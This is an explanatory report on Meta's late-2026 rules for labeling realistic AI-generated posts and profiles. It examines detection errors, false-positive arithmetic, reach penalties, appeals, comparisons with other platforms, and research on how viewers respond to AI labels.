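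It is unclear whether Facebook shows the same notice. EconoTimes writes that creators may receive one but doesn't specify the app, while KBY Technologies names only Instagram and Edits. For people who post directly to Facebook, the absence of a warning therefore doesn't show that Meta has found nothing.

The notice partly meets the Board's request for details about where media comes from, but it gives those details to the creator, who usually already knows how the picture was made. Viewers, who don't know, see only the label and the short explanation behind it.

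Because the apps can add the label automatically, it is less obvious which posts the penalty is for. If Meta finds clear metadata in a file, it could label the post and leave its reach alone. But it may prefer to leave labeling to the creator when it cannot tell whether an edit was minor. Or it may have weaker evidence of AI use, from a classifier or some other source, that it considers enough to limit a post but not to label it publicly. Meta's statements fit either explanation. The difference matters to creators because a mistaken label tells viewers that a real photograph is artificial but does not reduce its reach, whereas a mistaken restriction keeps the post from reaching new viewers.

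### The camera label

Instagram has also started to label some content as real. According to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026), the label reads "Captured with a camera" and identifies content verified as coming from a camera, including material with minor edits. KBY Technologies calls it the "camera capture" label and reports that it covers only photos and videos taken with the camera inside the Instagram app and that it does not affect reach. Facebook seems to have no equivalent for now.

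Limiting the label to Instagram's own camera makes verification much easier because the app records the picture itself and does not have to rely on metadata from another company's device. But most photographs don't qualify. Professionals who use a separate camera won't get the label, and neither will anyone who takes a picture with their phone's ordinary camera app and uploads it later. Instagram says that a post without the label is not necessarily AI.

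YouTube has a label with the same name that works with more kinds of equipment. YouTube says creators must record with a camera, app or other tool that supports version 2.1 or later of the C2PA standard. The tool attaches secure metadata that verifies the video's origin and whether anyone has altered its sound or pictures, and YouTube then shows "Captured with a camera" in the expanded description. This could cover far more videos than Instagram's method as manufacturers add C2PA to their devices, but it too works only if the metadata survives until upload.

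Neither label vouches for what the picture shows. A camera records a staged accident as faithfully as a real one.

### Real photos labeled and AI images missed

Instagram users complained about Meta's AI detection roughly three months before the December announcement. AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* summarizes a report in *The Verge* from the beginning of September 2026. Users said that Meta had automatically put an "AI Content" label on images they had neither created nor edited with generative AI, while actual AI images went unlabeled. *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reported the same two failures. The label's wording in these complaints suggests that Meta had begun to replace "AI info" with "AI content" on ordinary posts by early September.

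The background remover in Canva, a popular design program, was one trigger for Meta's AI detection, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026). The tool finds the outline of a person or object and deletes everything around it. It may use a trained model to do this, but it doesn't have to invent any part of the picture. The site suspects that Meta's system reacts to metadata or traces of processing instead of recognizing AI-generated content.

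Metadata could explain both kinds of error. If a design program marks every file edited with one of its AI features, Meta will label a real portrait whose background was removed with AI. If an AI generator adds no mark, or the mark is later lost, Meta will miss a fully generated portrait. But a classifier could make the same errors, and the complaints do not show whether metadata or a classifier was responsible. They also do not provide an error rate, since people whose posts Meta handled correctly had no reason to complain.

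Better software would solve only part of the problem. Hilbert and her coauthors say one of Meta's main problems is defining "materiality", the point at which an AI edit is large enough to matter to viewers. Software can show that someone used AI to replace a background, but deciding whether the replacement misleads anyone requires a judgment about the picture. Meta's exemption for minor edits now depends on that judgment.

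Instagram said in the announcement that "our systems may not always get this right", and Hutchinson concludes that wider enforcement could produce more false positives. Creators can ask for a review, but a wrongly flagged post may permanently lose viewers before Meta corrects the error.

### How often a flag would be right

Meta gave no error rate for its detection when it announced the rule. Even a detector that seems accurate could flag many posts by mistake.

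In a hypothetical set of one million unlabeled posts, 5 percent, or 50,000, need an AI label. A detector that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would correctly flag 40,000 posts and miss 10,000. It would also flag 9,500 of the 950,000 posts that need no label, so about 81 percent of its 49,500 flags would be correct.

Now suppose that only 0.5 percent of the posts need a label. The same detector catches 4,000 of these 5,000 posts, but it also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 others. Only 29 percent of its flags are right, although the detector itself has not changed. In general,

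share of flags that are right = (p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of posts that need a label, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of the other posts that it wrongly flags. When p is small, even a low f applies to so many posts that the mistakes outnumber the correct flags.

| Posts that need a label | Other posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
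|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 995 | 80% |

The rule could move Facebook from the top row of the table toward the middle one. If it persuades most honest creators to add the label, fewer of the remaining unlabeled posts will need one, and a larger share of Meta's flags will fall on people who have done nothing wrong. To prevent this, Meta would have to reduce its false positives as compliance improves. In the example, it would have to cut them to a tenth to keep its flags about as reliable. Raising the detector's threshold could achieve this, but Meta would then miss more of the AI-generated posts that creators deliberately leave unlabeled.

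At an error rate of 1 percent, someone who shared 100 real photographs would have a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong flag if errors were random. But errors probably cluster. Most people may never get a wrong flag, while a jeweler who uses the same program to remove the background from every product photo could get one on nearly every post. Meta's software might then classify the jeweler's account as one that repeatedly leaves off the label.

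## What happens to a post without the label

A post that Meta restricts for lacking a label may lose a few views or most of its audience, depending on how much it relied on recommendations and how long the restriction lasts.

### From the flag to the fix

Suppose a Page about mountain railways posts an AI-generated picture of a steam train crossing a viaduct that doesn't exist. The picture looks like a photograph, and the Page's owner forgets to label it. At first, Facebook treats it like any other post, so it shows the picture to the Page's followers and may recommend it to other people who like trains.

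Facebook stops recommending the post once Meta detects AI-generated content in it. That could be within seconds of the upload or after thousands of strangers have seen the picture, and it is unclear which is more common. Meta also notifies the creator. Without a notice, the Page's owner would see only a drop in views, which could also mean that people had lost interest in trains. Creators have long complained of "shadow bans", in which a platform limits their posts without telling them.

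KBY Technologies reports that followers can still see the picture. They can presumably also share it, and their friends would then see it as a post from someone they know rather than as a recommendation. A restricted post can therefore still spread widely if enough followers share it.

Lacsina reports that creators can have the restriction lifted by adding the missing disclosure. The owner of the railway Page can do this easily, because AI did make the picture. Lacsina does not say how long Meta takes to lift the restriction, but it has little to check once the creator has admitted using AI. The post is then eligible for recommendations again, though Facebook may not recommend it, and it may not get back the views it missed.

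A photographer who photographed a real viaduct in the snow should ask for a review instead. According to KBY Technologies, Instagram says it processes most reviews quickly. KBY Technologies also cites a report by the technology site Thurrott that most should take no more than a few days, but advises readers to treat this as an estimate. Facebook creators have the same right to a review, but it is unclear whether the same timing applies. It is also unclear whether an employee or software decides the review, and whether the photographer can submit evidence, such as the camera's original file.

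This gives the photographer a reason to falsely label the real photograph as AI-generated. Adding the label would probably restore the photograph's reach sooner than waiting for a review, and Meta says the label carries no penalty, so a photographer who cares mostly about views might accept it. Every creator who does this makes the labels less accurate, and Meta may never learn that its software was wrong, because the creator would appear to agree with the finding.

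### What it means to be eligible for recommendations

Meta had a system for withholding recommendations long before the December rule. In August 2020, it published its *Recommendation Guidelines*, which set out what its apps may suggest to people. Under these guidelines, content that does not meet the standards is still allowed on the apps, but Meta won't recommend it. The company said it had consulted 50 experts on recommender systems, free expression, safety and digital rights.

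The guidelines are stricter than the Community Standards because, according to Meta's help page *What are recommendations on Facebook?*, recommended content comes from accounts the viewer has not chosen to follow. Someone who sees the railway Page's pictures in Feed without following the Page, for example, is relying on Facebook's choice. Meta therefore tries not to recommend anything low-quality, objectionable or particularly sensitive, or anything unsuitable for younger viewers.

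The same reasoning supports the December rule fairly well. Followers may know that the Page posts pictures of railways that were never built. A stranger who sees one of these pictures without knowing that is more likely to take it for a photograph. But the reasoning doesn't apply to a Page that poses as a news outlet. Its followers don't know that its videos are fake, and the rule leaves those videos in their feeds.

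Losing eligibility is also different from being ranked lower in Feed. Most people have more posts waiting than they could read in one session, so Facebook ranks them. According to the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a regular report on what Americans see in Feed, the ranking software gives each post a relevance score based on signals such as the viewer's friends, the Pages they follow, their comments and their survey answers. A higher score typically puts the post closer to the top. When Meta reduces a post's distribution in Feed, it moves the post down, so people who stop scrolling early don't see it.

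Meta has separate rules for this kind of reduction, the Content Distribution Guidelines, which it published in September 2021. *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) describes a December update that revised the definitions of three kinds of content: posts that nearly or probably break the Community Standards, sensational health content, and unoriginal videos. A post promoting a miracle cure can therefore appear lower in the feeds of people who follow the account, which the reported AI rule does not provide for.

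| What Meta does | What followers see in Feed | Whether Facebook may recommend the post |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the post | Nothing | No |
| Reduces its distribution in Feed | The post, but lower down | Depends on the Recommendation Guidelines |
| Makes it ineligible for recommendations | The post, with no announced change in its ranking | No |
| Adds an AI label and does nothing else | The post with a label | Yes, if it meets the other guidelines |

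In practice, recommendations and followers' feeds may be less separate than the table shows. On Instagram, one AI system orders posts from accounts a person follows and another supplies suggested posts, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. Instagram can therefore block a post in one system without changing the other. But a post that isn't recommended gets fewer likes and comments. If Facebook's ranking software treats these as signs of quality, the post could also rank lower in followers' feeds, even though Meta has not ordered a reduction there.

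### What "reduced reach" means on Facebook

News reports describe the penalty in several ways. Bell (2026) writes in *Meta Will Start Penalizing Accounts That Don't Label 'Realistic' AI Content* that Meta will reduce creators' reach. Hutchinson writes that Facebook demotes the posts from recommendations, but in his article on Instagram he writes that the app removes them. EconoTimes writes that posts may lose recommendation eligibility. These could be three different penalties. "Reduced" might mean Facebook shows the post to half as many people, and "demoted" might mean it recommends the post less often.

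Meta says creators can add the label or ask for a review "to become eligible for recommendations again", so a restricted post must have been ineligible. This means Facebook stops recommending the post altogether, which reduces its reach. "Reduced reach" probably does not mean a lower position in followers' feeds.

It is less clear where Facebook restricts a post than where Instagram does. Facebook has no equivalent of Instagram's Explore page, so the restriction should mainly affect recommended posts in Feed and Reels. It is unclear whether a restricted post can still appear in Facebook's search results.

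### How many views come from recommendations

Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much reach is at stake. In the second quarter of 2026, recommendations accounted for 36.6 percent of views in Facebook's US Feed, down from 39.0 percent in the first quarter. Posts from friends accounted for 20.2 percent, posts in groups people had joined for 14.6 percent, and posts from public accounts they followed for 14.8 percent. The remaining 13.8 percent came from less common products, such as Events, and from errors in the records.

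For a Page, the overall figure probably understates the importance of recommendations, since posts from friends and groups make up much of the total. Recommendations produced about 71 percent of the views that came from either recommendations or followed public accounts (36.6 out of 51.4). The figures also exclude views outside Feed, such as those in Facebook's video section, where people are likely to see even more from accounts they don't follow. But these are shares of all views, so a few viral posts count for more than thousands of posts that hardly anyone saw. An ordinary post from a small local Page may get almost no views from recommendations.

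Meta counts a view whenever a post, including a video, covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second, so a view can involve little attention. Someone who scrolls past the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one person to the post's reach. A post that loses 80 percent of its views may therefore lose a larger or smaller share of its reach.

Two invented posts show how much the source of the views matters. Both would normally get 10,000 views. The railway Page's picture would get 8,000 of them from recommendations, because train pictures do well with strangers. A village bakery posts an AI-generated picture of a cake to announce its new opening hours, and would get only 2,000 from recommendations, since most of its viewers already follow it. If Facebook never recommends either post and nothing else changes, the share of views lost is

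recommended views ÷ total expected views

which is 80 percent for the railway Page and 20 percent for the bakery. Both Pages have made the same mistake, but the railway Page pays four times as much for it.

The calculation leaves out some indirect effects. Strangers who like the train picture may share it with friends or follow the Page, so the railway Page could also lose some views that do not count as recommendations. But followers who would have seen the picture as a recommendation from another account may instead see it directly from the Page.

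### What a few days' delay costs

For a creator who fixes the problem, the loss depends on how long the fix takes, because Facebook and Instagram increasingly favor new videos. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag* reports from Meta's first-quarter earnings that same-day posts made up more than 30 percent of recommended reels on the two apps in early 2026, more than double the share a year earlier.

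One can use this figure for a rough estimate. Suppose a post gets 30 percent of its recommended views on its first day, 30 percent of the remainder on the second, and so on. Suppose also that Meta restricts the post as soon as it goes up and that the missed views never come back. If the restriction lasts d days, then

views lost = R × (1 − 0.7ᵈ)

where R is the number of views that the post would have received from recommendations in its lifetime.

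| How long the restriction lasts | Railway Page's loss (8,000 recommended views) | Bakery's loss (2,000 recommended views) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 118 | 30 |
| One day | 2,400 | 600 |
| Three days | 5,256 | 1,314 |
| One week | 7,341 | 1,835 |
| Forever | 8,000 | 2,000 |

A creator who reads the notice and adds the label within an hour loses almost nothing. A photographer who waits three days for a successful review loses about two-thirds of the recommended views, even though Meta made the mistake. The loss is worse for topical posts, such as a real photograph of a flooded street, which is of little use once the water has gone down.

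The estimate may be too pessimistic for other posts. Older videos still make up most of the recommended reels, so a picture of a viaduct could still do well a week late. Facebook might also treat a restored post as newly published, though nothing in the reported rule guarantees this. A photographer could instead delete the picture and post it again, but would lose the existing comments, and Meta's software might well flag the copy too.

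If Meta takes several days to detect that a post is AI-generated, even a permanent restriction does little to limit its reach, because the post has already received most of its views from recommendations. The restriction is therefore least effective against fakes that spread quickly.

### Whether limiting distribution works in practice

Meta has not published figures on how many views restricted posts lose under the December rule, which is only a few days old. Most of the existing evidence is about misinformation posts, which the company has ranked lower in Feed for years.

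In 2018, Facebook said that showing a story lower in Feed after fact-checkers rated it false cut its future views by more than 80 percent on average. The company did not release the data behind this figure. Fact-checkers also tend to rate stories when they are already popular, and popular stories lose views over time anyway. Without a comparison with similar stories that Facebook did not rank lower, one cannot tell how much of the drop came from the lower ranking.

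*The Verge* reported in March 2022, from internal documents, that a fault had stopped Facebook's ranking software from properly reducing the reach of some harmful posts for about six months. Views of posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide. Meta described the increases as small and temporary. If the fault switched off the reduction completely, a 30 percent rise would mean that the reduction normally cut views by about 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3), far less than 80 percent. But the fault may have been partial, in which case the reduction normally cuts views by more than that.

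*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-designed test, an experiment run with Meta on 23,377 consenting Facebook users during the 2020 US election. For some randomly chosen users, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and groups. These users saw about a third less from such sources than the comparison group did. Because users were assigned at random, the lower ranking must have caused the difference. The reduction was partial because people still saw many posts from accounts they had chosen to follow.

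All three cases suggest that Facebook can reduce views substantially, but none of them measures the effect of losing eligibility for recommendations. A lower ranking makes a view less likely, whereas a block on recommendations should cut recommended views to zero. The block's effect in practice therefore depends mainly on whether Meta applies it reliably and to the right posts. The 2022 fault shows that the software for limiting distribution can fail for months.

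### How well Meta corrects its mistakes

The value of a review depends on how many mistakes it catches and how fast, but Meta has published neither figure for AI labels. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) does give a general measure of mistakes, "enforcement precision", which averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta presents this as a measure of over-enforcement, so roughly nine in 100 actions on Facebook were apparently mistakes.

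The 91 percent figure covers enforcement generally, and the detection of unlabeled AI content may be better or worse. A nude picture is easier to recognize than a photograph edited just enough to need a label. If precision for AI labels were also 91 percent, nine of every hundred restricted posts would not have needed a label. That error rate may be tolerable because Meta can reverse the restriction, provided it does so while the post is still relevant.

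Meta employees criticized the company's automated moderation in a *Guardian* report on 25 November 2026, a week before the announcement. Harrison Dupré cites this report.

Meta has some evidence for its reply that its AI has helped. In its enforcement report, the company credits large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity and sexual activity. The prevalence of such content on Facebook fell by roughly 30 percent, from 0.10–0.11 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to world events.

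But a fall in nudity shows only that Meta now misses less of it. It doesn't show how many innocent posts the software restricts, and those wrongful restrictions are the only errors that matter to the photographer with the real viaduct. The staff and the company could both be right if the software catches more bad posts than before and also makes more decisions that nobody can explain.

A review can fix a mistake only if it brings in something that the first decision lacked. Suppose Meta flagged the viaduct picture because an editing program had recorded the use of an AI tool in the file. Software that reads the same file again will find the same record and reach the same answer. An employee could see that the tool had only removed a speck of dust from the sky. But having an employee check costs much more than rerunning the software, and Meta's move toward automation suggests that many reviews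 will not involve a person. The "few days" that Thurrott reports is consistent with a queue for human reviewers, but it is weak evidence for one.

To judge the process, outsiders would need to know how many creators ask for a review, how many succeed, and how long a review usually takes. A high success rate might mean that the first decisions were careless, while a low one could mean either that the flags were accurate or that the reviews were superficial. Meta could find out which explanation is right by having its staff recheck a random sample of restricted posts, including those whose creators never asked for a review.

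### Penalties on other platforms

YouTube introduced its own disclosure rule in 2024, in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. Google has warned on its help page for YouTube creators that YouTube may add a label they cannot remove, and that creators who consistently fail to disclose may have videos removed or lose their place in the program that shares advertising revenue with them.

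YouTube can therefore penalize persistent offenders more harshly than Meta's rule does for a single post, but it can do less about a first offense. If YouTube adds the label itself, viewers get the information at once and the video does not have to be removed from recommendations. Meta also adds some labels automatically, but when it restricts a post instead, the account's followers still see the picture without a label until the creator acts. YouTube has since made its labels easier to see. On long videos, the label for photorealistic AI content now appears directly below the player, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

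TikTok has required labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio since 2023, and has told creators that it may remove content without one. Removal is harsher than anything in Meta's labeling rule because it hides the post from followers too, so mistakes do more harm. If TikTok wrongly removes a real photograph, nobody can see it until the creator wins an appeal, whereas on Facebook the bakery's regular customers would still find out when the shop opens.

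X has no comparable general rule requiring users to label realistic AI content, although it bans some deceptive media. In March 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that people who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the AI would lose their share of X's advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. This penalty covers only armed-conflict videos, and it has no effect on an account that posts them for political reasons and earns no money from X.

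The music streaming service Deezer differs most from Meta in how it treats AI content. It reported in October 2026 that it labels fully AI-generated tracks and also keeps them out of its recommendations. Musicians gain nothing by disclosing that AI made a song, because Deezer won't recommend it either way. Deezer therefore has to find AI tracks with its own software and cannot expect much help from uploaders. The policy makes sense if the aim is to protect human musicians from competition with large numbers of cheaply made tracks, as well as to tell listeners what they are hearing.

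Meta wants people to disclose AI-generated content, so it has to keep the disadvantages of labeling small. It has promised not to penalize labeled posts, but that promise covers only what Meta itself does to them. Facebook ranks posts by how much it predicts people will value them, so if viewers scroll past labeled pictures more quickly, a labeled post could still get fewer views than the same picture would have without the label.

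## Restrictions on whole accounts and the label for AI-generated people

Meta can also stop recommending an entire account, including posts that break no rule, for either of two reasons. The first is that the account repeatedly publishes realistic AI-generated posts without the label. The second is that a Page features an AI-generated person but has no label on the Page itself, even if every post has an AI label.

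### Accounts that repeatedly omit the label

Facebook will restrict the whole profile or Page of a creator who repeatedly fails to label AI-generated posts, Hutchinson reports. KBY Technologies, citing Meta's policy page, reports that such accounts can become ineligible for recommendation altogether. Facebook would then stop recommending even the account's real photographs and correctly labeled AI pictures to people who don't follow it, though followers can presumably still see them.

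Restricting a whole account can reduce its views far more than restricting one post. Suppose the railway Page publishes 20 pictures a month, and each would get 10,000 views, 8,000 of them from recommendations. If Facebook never recommends one unlabeled picture, the Page loses 8,000 of its 200,000 monthly views, or 4 percent. If Facebook recommends nothing from the Page for a month, it loses 160,000 views, or 80 percent.

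Meta does not seem to have published how many missing labels count as repeated failure, over what period it counts them, or how long the restriction lasts. KBY Technologies adds that Meta has not said how many accounts it expects to affect. In March, the Oversight Board asked for the criteria as well as the penalties.

How Meta counts flags matters because its software makes mistakes. If Meta restricted any account with three or more flags in a month, and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of real photographs at random, a news photographer who posted 300 real photographs a month would have about a 58 percent chance of being restricted that month. Someone who posted 30 would have about a 0.3 percent chance. Counting flags as a share of an account's posts would be fairer to accounts that post often, but it would also let a Page avoid restriction by mixing a few unlabeled fakes with hundreds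 of harmless pictures.

The remedies are the same as for a single restricted post, according to KBY Technologies' description of the Instagram version. It is unclear whether the creator has to label every flagged post or only some, and whether a late label erases the violation. If a late label does erase it, a creator could leave off every label and add one only when Meta sends a notice, without risking the account. If it doesn't, someone who forgets a few times a year could build up a record they can't correct. Meta could avoid the second problem by letting old violations expire.

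### Which Pages need the "AI-generated Page" label

Hutchinson reports that Facebook will limit the reach of Pages that regularly post content featuring an AI-generated person if they don't add the label for Pages. This requirement does not depend on past violations. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta said it wants people to know when a Page features such a person "rather than a real one".

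The phrase "regularly post content featuring an AI-generated person" could cover many Pages, including one about Roman history that illustrates every post with AI-generated soldiers, even though readers wouldn't assume that a soldier runs the Page. KBY Technologies describes the rule more narrowly, as one for accounts built around AI-generated people. Free Press Journal's *Instagram tightens AI rules, limits reach of undisclosed AI-generated profiles* explains that Instagram's version depends on the identity an account presents, not on the use of AI in individual posts. This narrower reading fits Meta's stated purpose better, and under it the history Page needs labels only on its realistic pictures.

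| | Repeatedly unlabeled posts | Missing "AI-generated Page" label |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to the restriction | Several realistic AI posts without a label; number unknown | A Page that features an AI-generated person and doesn't disclose it |
| What the account can lose | Recommendations for all its posts | Recommendations for the Page |
| How it recovers | By adding labels or through a review; details unclear | By adding the Page label or winning an appeal |

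According to Estadão's *Meta tem novas regras e rótulos para conteúdos feitos por IA*, Facebook notifies unlabeled Pages, which can then check whether they have lost their eligibility. The restriction lasts until the Page adds the label or wins an appeal. Estadão also reports that Pages keep their reach if they add the label on their own initiative.

*Instagram will limit the reach of unlabelled AI profiles* (Fernandez, 2026) cites a report that Instagram's account label is separate from the labels on individual posts, so labeling every post does not cover the profile. A Page with the account label probably still has to label its realistic posts, though this is inferred from the lack of an exception in the reported rule.

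Instagram shows the account label on the profile, but shows it beside a post only if the post has no AI notice of its own, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Someone who sees a properly labeled picture of an invented woman on a beach therefore learns that AI made the picture, but not that the woman doesn't exist. Unless they open her profile, they might assume that a real woman had used AI to put herself on the beach. If Facebook displays its labels in the same way, the Page label will mostly inform people who visit the Page.

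### From "AI creator" to "AI-generated Page"

The account label began as a voluntary badge. On 4 May 2026, Instagram announced a test of an "AI creator" label for people who "often create with AI". Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* called it more explicit than the "AI info" label, which told viewers only that a post might have involved AI. MediaPost reported that the new label would not affect recommendations. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label* welcomed the idea but argued that Instagram should enforce it.

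The label's name was also a problem. TechSpot's *Instagram is making it harder for AI-generated personas to pass themselves off* points out that "AI creator" could suggest a real person who creates things with AI. People could see the label on an invented fitness model's account and still think the model was real.

On 31 August, Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and began to require it for accounts that feature an AI-generated person. *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the new label came with a note that the account's images may feature AI-generated characters. Accounts with the old label could confirm that the new one applied to them or remove it. According to TechRepublic, Meta told the technology site CNET that creators could already add the label and that detection and notices would follow over the next few weeks.

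The August change made the label stricter but narrower. In May, an account that posted only AI-generated landscapes could call itself an "AI creator," but "AI-generated profile" doesn't describe it because it features no invented person. The new label warns viewers more clearly about fake people but doesn't help them recognize other accounts that rely heavily on AI.

Facebook followed on 2 December, when it replaced its own "AI creator" label with "AI-generated Page".

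### Three accounts that use AI

For the simplest case, suppose a company builds a Page around an invented travel blogger called Mia, generates all her pictures and writes her captions in the first person. Meta's rule requires the "AI-generated Page" label. By inference, each realistic picture of Mia also needs its own label, so the company could break both rules at once. If it labels only the pictures, the Page could lose recommendations, while repeatedly failing to label the pictures could eventually lead to a restriction even if the Page has its label.

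A real travel blogger who sometimes posts AI-generated pictures does not need the account label on Instagram. Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles* quotes the company as exempting "creators who simply use AI tools as part of their creative process", such as for editing photos or getting help with captions. Facebook probably applies the same exemption, though this is an inference. The blogger still has to label a realistic AI picture of a beach, and can lose recommendations for the whole account if they repeatedly fail to label such pictures.

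The hardest case is a real person who appears through an AI double. A language teacher might have software copy her face and voice, then type her lessons for the double to deliver. Each video needs a label because viewers could mistake it for a real recording. Her Page may also need one, depending on what "AI-generated person" means. Instagram says its account label applies when the person featured "was generated or substantially created with AI". The figure on the screen fits that description, but the teacher exists, and the Page presents her true identity.

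Meta's stated purpose suggests that she doesn't need the account label, since none of her followers will later discover that she isn't real. The label might even mislead her students into thinking she doesn't exist. But it is only an inference that she doesn't need the label, and Meta's software may not be able to tell her double from an invented teacher. If the double appears in almost every video, adding the label is the safer choice for her reach, though she would have to decide whether her students would misunderstand it.

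Some fake identities are made from footage of real people. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* describes a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos from human creators and used AI to change their faces so that they appeared to have Down syndrome. Some of the accounts linked to pages where they sold the videos. These accounts present people who do not exist, even though much of the footage may be real. The words "substantially created" probably cover them, although again Meta has not given this example.

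### How AI personas have responded

Aitana Lopez, an AI-generated influencer, was among the accounts due to move from "AI creator" to the new label, according to The Verge's *Instagram cracks down on AI accounts pretending to be human*. It is unclear how other well-known personas responded, or whether Lopez's profile carries the label in December, since account owners could remove it after the change. Meta does not seem to have published how many accounts use the label.

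Even if every famous AI persona adopted the label, that would be little evidence that other accounts will, because an influencer who is famous for being artificial reveals nothing by adding it. An account that people follow because they think the woman in the pictures is real has much more to lose, so its owner may prefer to leave the label off and risk detection by Meta's software.

### What an account label adds

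The best argument for an account label is that people may follow, trust or pay a person who doesn't exist. Labels on individual posts don't prevent this very well, because real people can post AI-generated pictures too. Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* found half a dozen synthetic influencers, with roughly a million Instagram followers in total, that had posted fake photos with celebrities to attract more followers. One set of pictures with John Cena received over 3.2 million likes. All but one of the accounts had a profile on Fanvue, a site where people can pay for explicit pictures of AI personas.

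Other personas pose as experts or companions. Net Influencer describes two investigations from the summer. *The New York Times* identified hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness figures who promoted supplements or made health claims. *WIRED* found more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men promoting a dating app, some of whom reportedly sent people direct messages asking them to sign up. A label on a post is of little help to someone who gets a private message, but they can see a label on the profile if they check who is writing to them.

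People who already follow such an account still see its posts without any warning, so the penalty does little for them. The operator of a persona that earns money from a few thousand loyal subscribers could therefore ignore the rule for quite some time, although the persona would gain new subscribers more slowly.

TechSpot objects that the account label, like the labels on posts, works only if Meta detects the AI or the user discloses it. Detection here differs from finding AI in a single file because Meta has to decide whether the same person appears across an account's posts, whether that person is artificial, and whether the account presents them as its identity. Fernandez notes that Hutchinson's August report omitted both Instagram's detection method and the size of the reduction in reach.

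If Meta made a mistake, a real model with heavily retouched pictures might have to convince it that she exists. TechRepublic reports that Instagram restores an account's eligibility after a successful appeal. Creators appeal through Account Status, a dashboard that shows whether Instagram has restricted their posts or profile. *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 users who post pole dancing content about this tool, and LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* summarizes their verdict in its title. The survey did not concern AI labels, and pole dancers are an unusual group because their posts often come close to Meta's limits on nudity. But they know the appeal system well, and the model would have to use the same one.

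TechSpot also complains, as Bell did, that the account label doesn't cover other mass-produced AI content. A Page that posts hundreds of labeled AI sunsets doesn't need the account label, even if humans made little or none of its content. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop people from mistaking an invented person for a real one, but it doesn't help users who want to see less AI-generated content.

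Spotify comes closer to what those users want. The badge it introduced for AI personas in August 2026 reportedly removes them from recommendations. Like Deezer, Spotify can't count on the people behind the personas to declare them. Facebook limits the reach of personas that lack its label, which gives the people behind Mia a reason to admit that she is invented. Once they do, however, Facebook can recommend her to as many strangers as it would a real travel blogger.

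## What AI labels do to viewers

Suppose Mia's Page has all its labels, and Facebook recommends one of her beach pictures to a stranger. If the stranger notices the label, they may doubt that the beach exists, think less of whoever runs the Page, or be less inclined to like or share the picture. These effects don't always occur together. In some experiments, people believed a labeled post less but were about as willing to share it.

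Most of the evidence comes from online surveys in which researchers show a post with a label to one randomly chosen group and the same post without the label to another. Unlike people using Facebook, participants look at the posts knowing they will be asked questions afterward.

### Noticing the label

In October 2024, Facebook users tapped the "AI info" label or otherwise acted on it only about 7 times per 100,000 views. This rate doesn't show how many people noticed the label, because Meta counts a view whenever the app renders it, whether or not anyone looks. Someone who reads the label and scrolls on is counted the same way as someone who never saw it. Meta's totals would be the same if people noticed the label in half of those views and acted on it about once per 7,300 times they noticed it, or if they noticed it in only 1 percent of views and acted on it about once per 146 times.

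People also have little reason to tap the label. The words "AI info" already convey the main point, and someone who has read the explanation once does not need to read it again. Facebook showed about 13 billion labels a day, so regular users must have seen them many times.

The figures for Threads, Meta's text-based app, are another reason for caution. Its users acted on labels about 480,000 times in 150 million views, or 320 times per 100,000 views, more than 40 times the rate on Facebook. The layout of the app, the kind of posts or accidental taps could all affect the rate, so the gap is very unlikely to reflect only how observant users are.

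Surveys provide better evidence because researchers can ask people what they think they saw. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people. All ten led people to believe AI had generated or edited the content, but how much they trusted the label depended on its design.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each survey participant a single post with a small banner under the picture, and some participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the banner at first. More people would probably miss it in a busy feed.

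Others may see a label and not remember it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Participants had trouble recalling where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes.

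*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at faces labeled as AI-generated or human-made. Adding a label strengthened the brain's early response to a face, with no clear difference between the two labels. At that stage, people may have been reacting more to the presence of a label than to its meaning. There was no evidence that they could reliably tell from a face alone whether AI had made it. When the label was wrong, the response matched the label better than the face's real origin, so Facebook could easily mislead viewers by wrongly labeling a real portrait as AI-generated.

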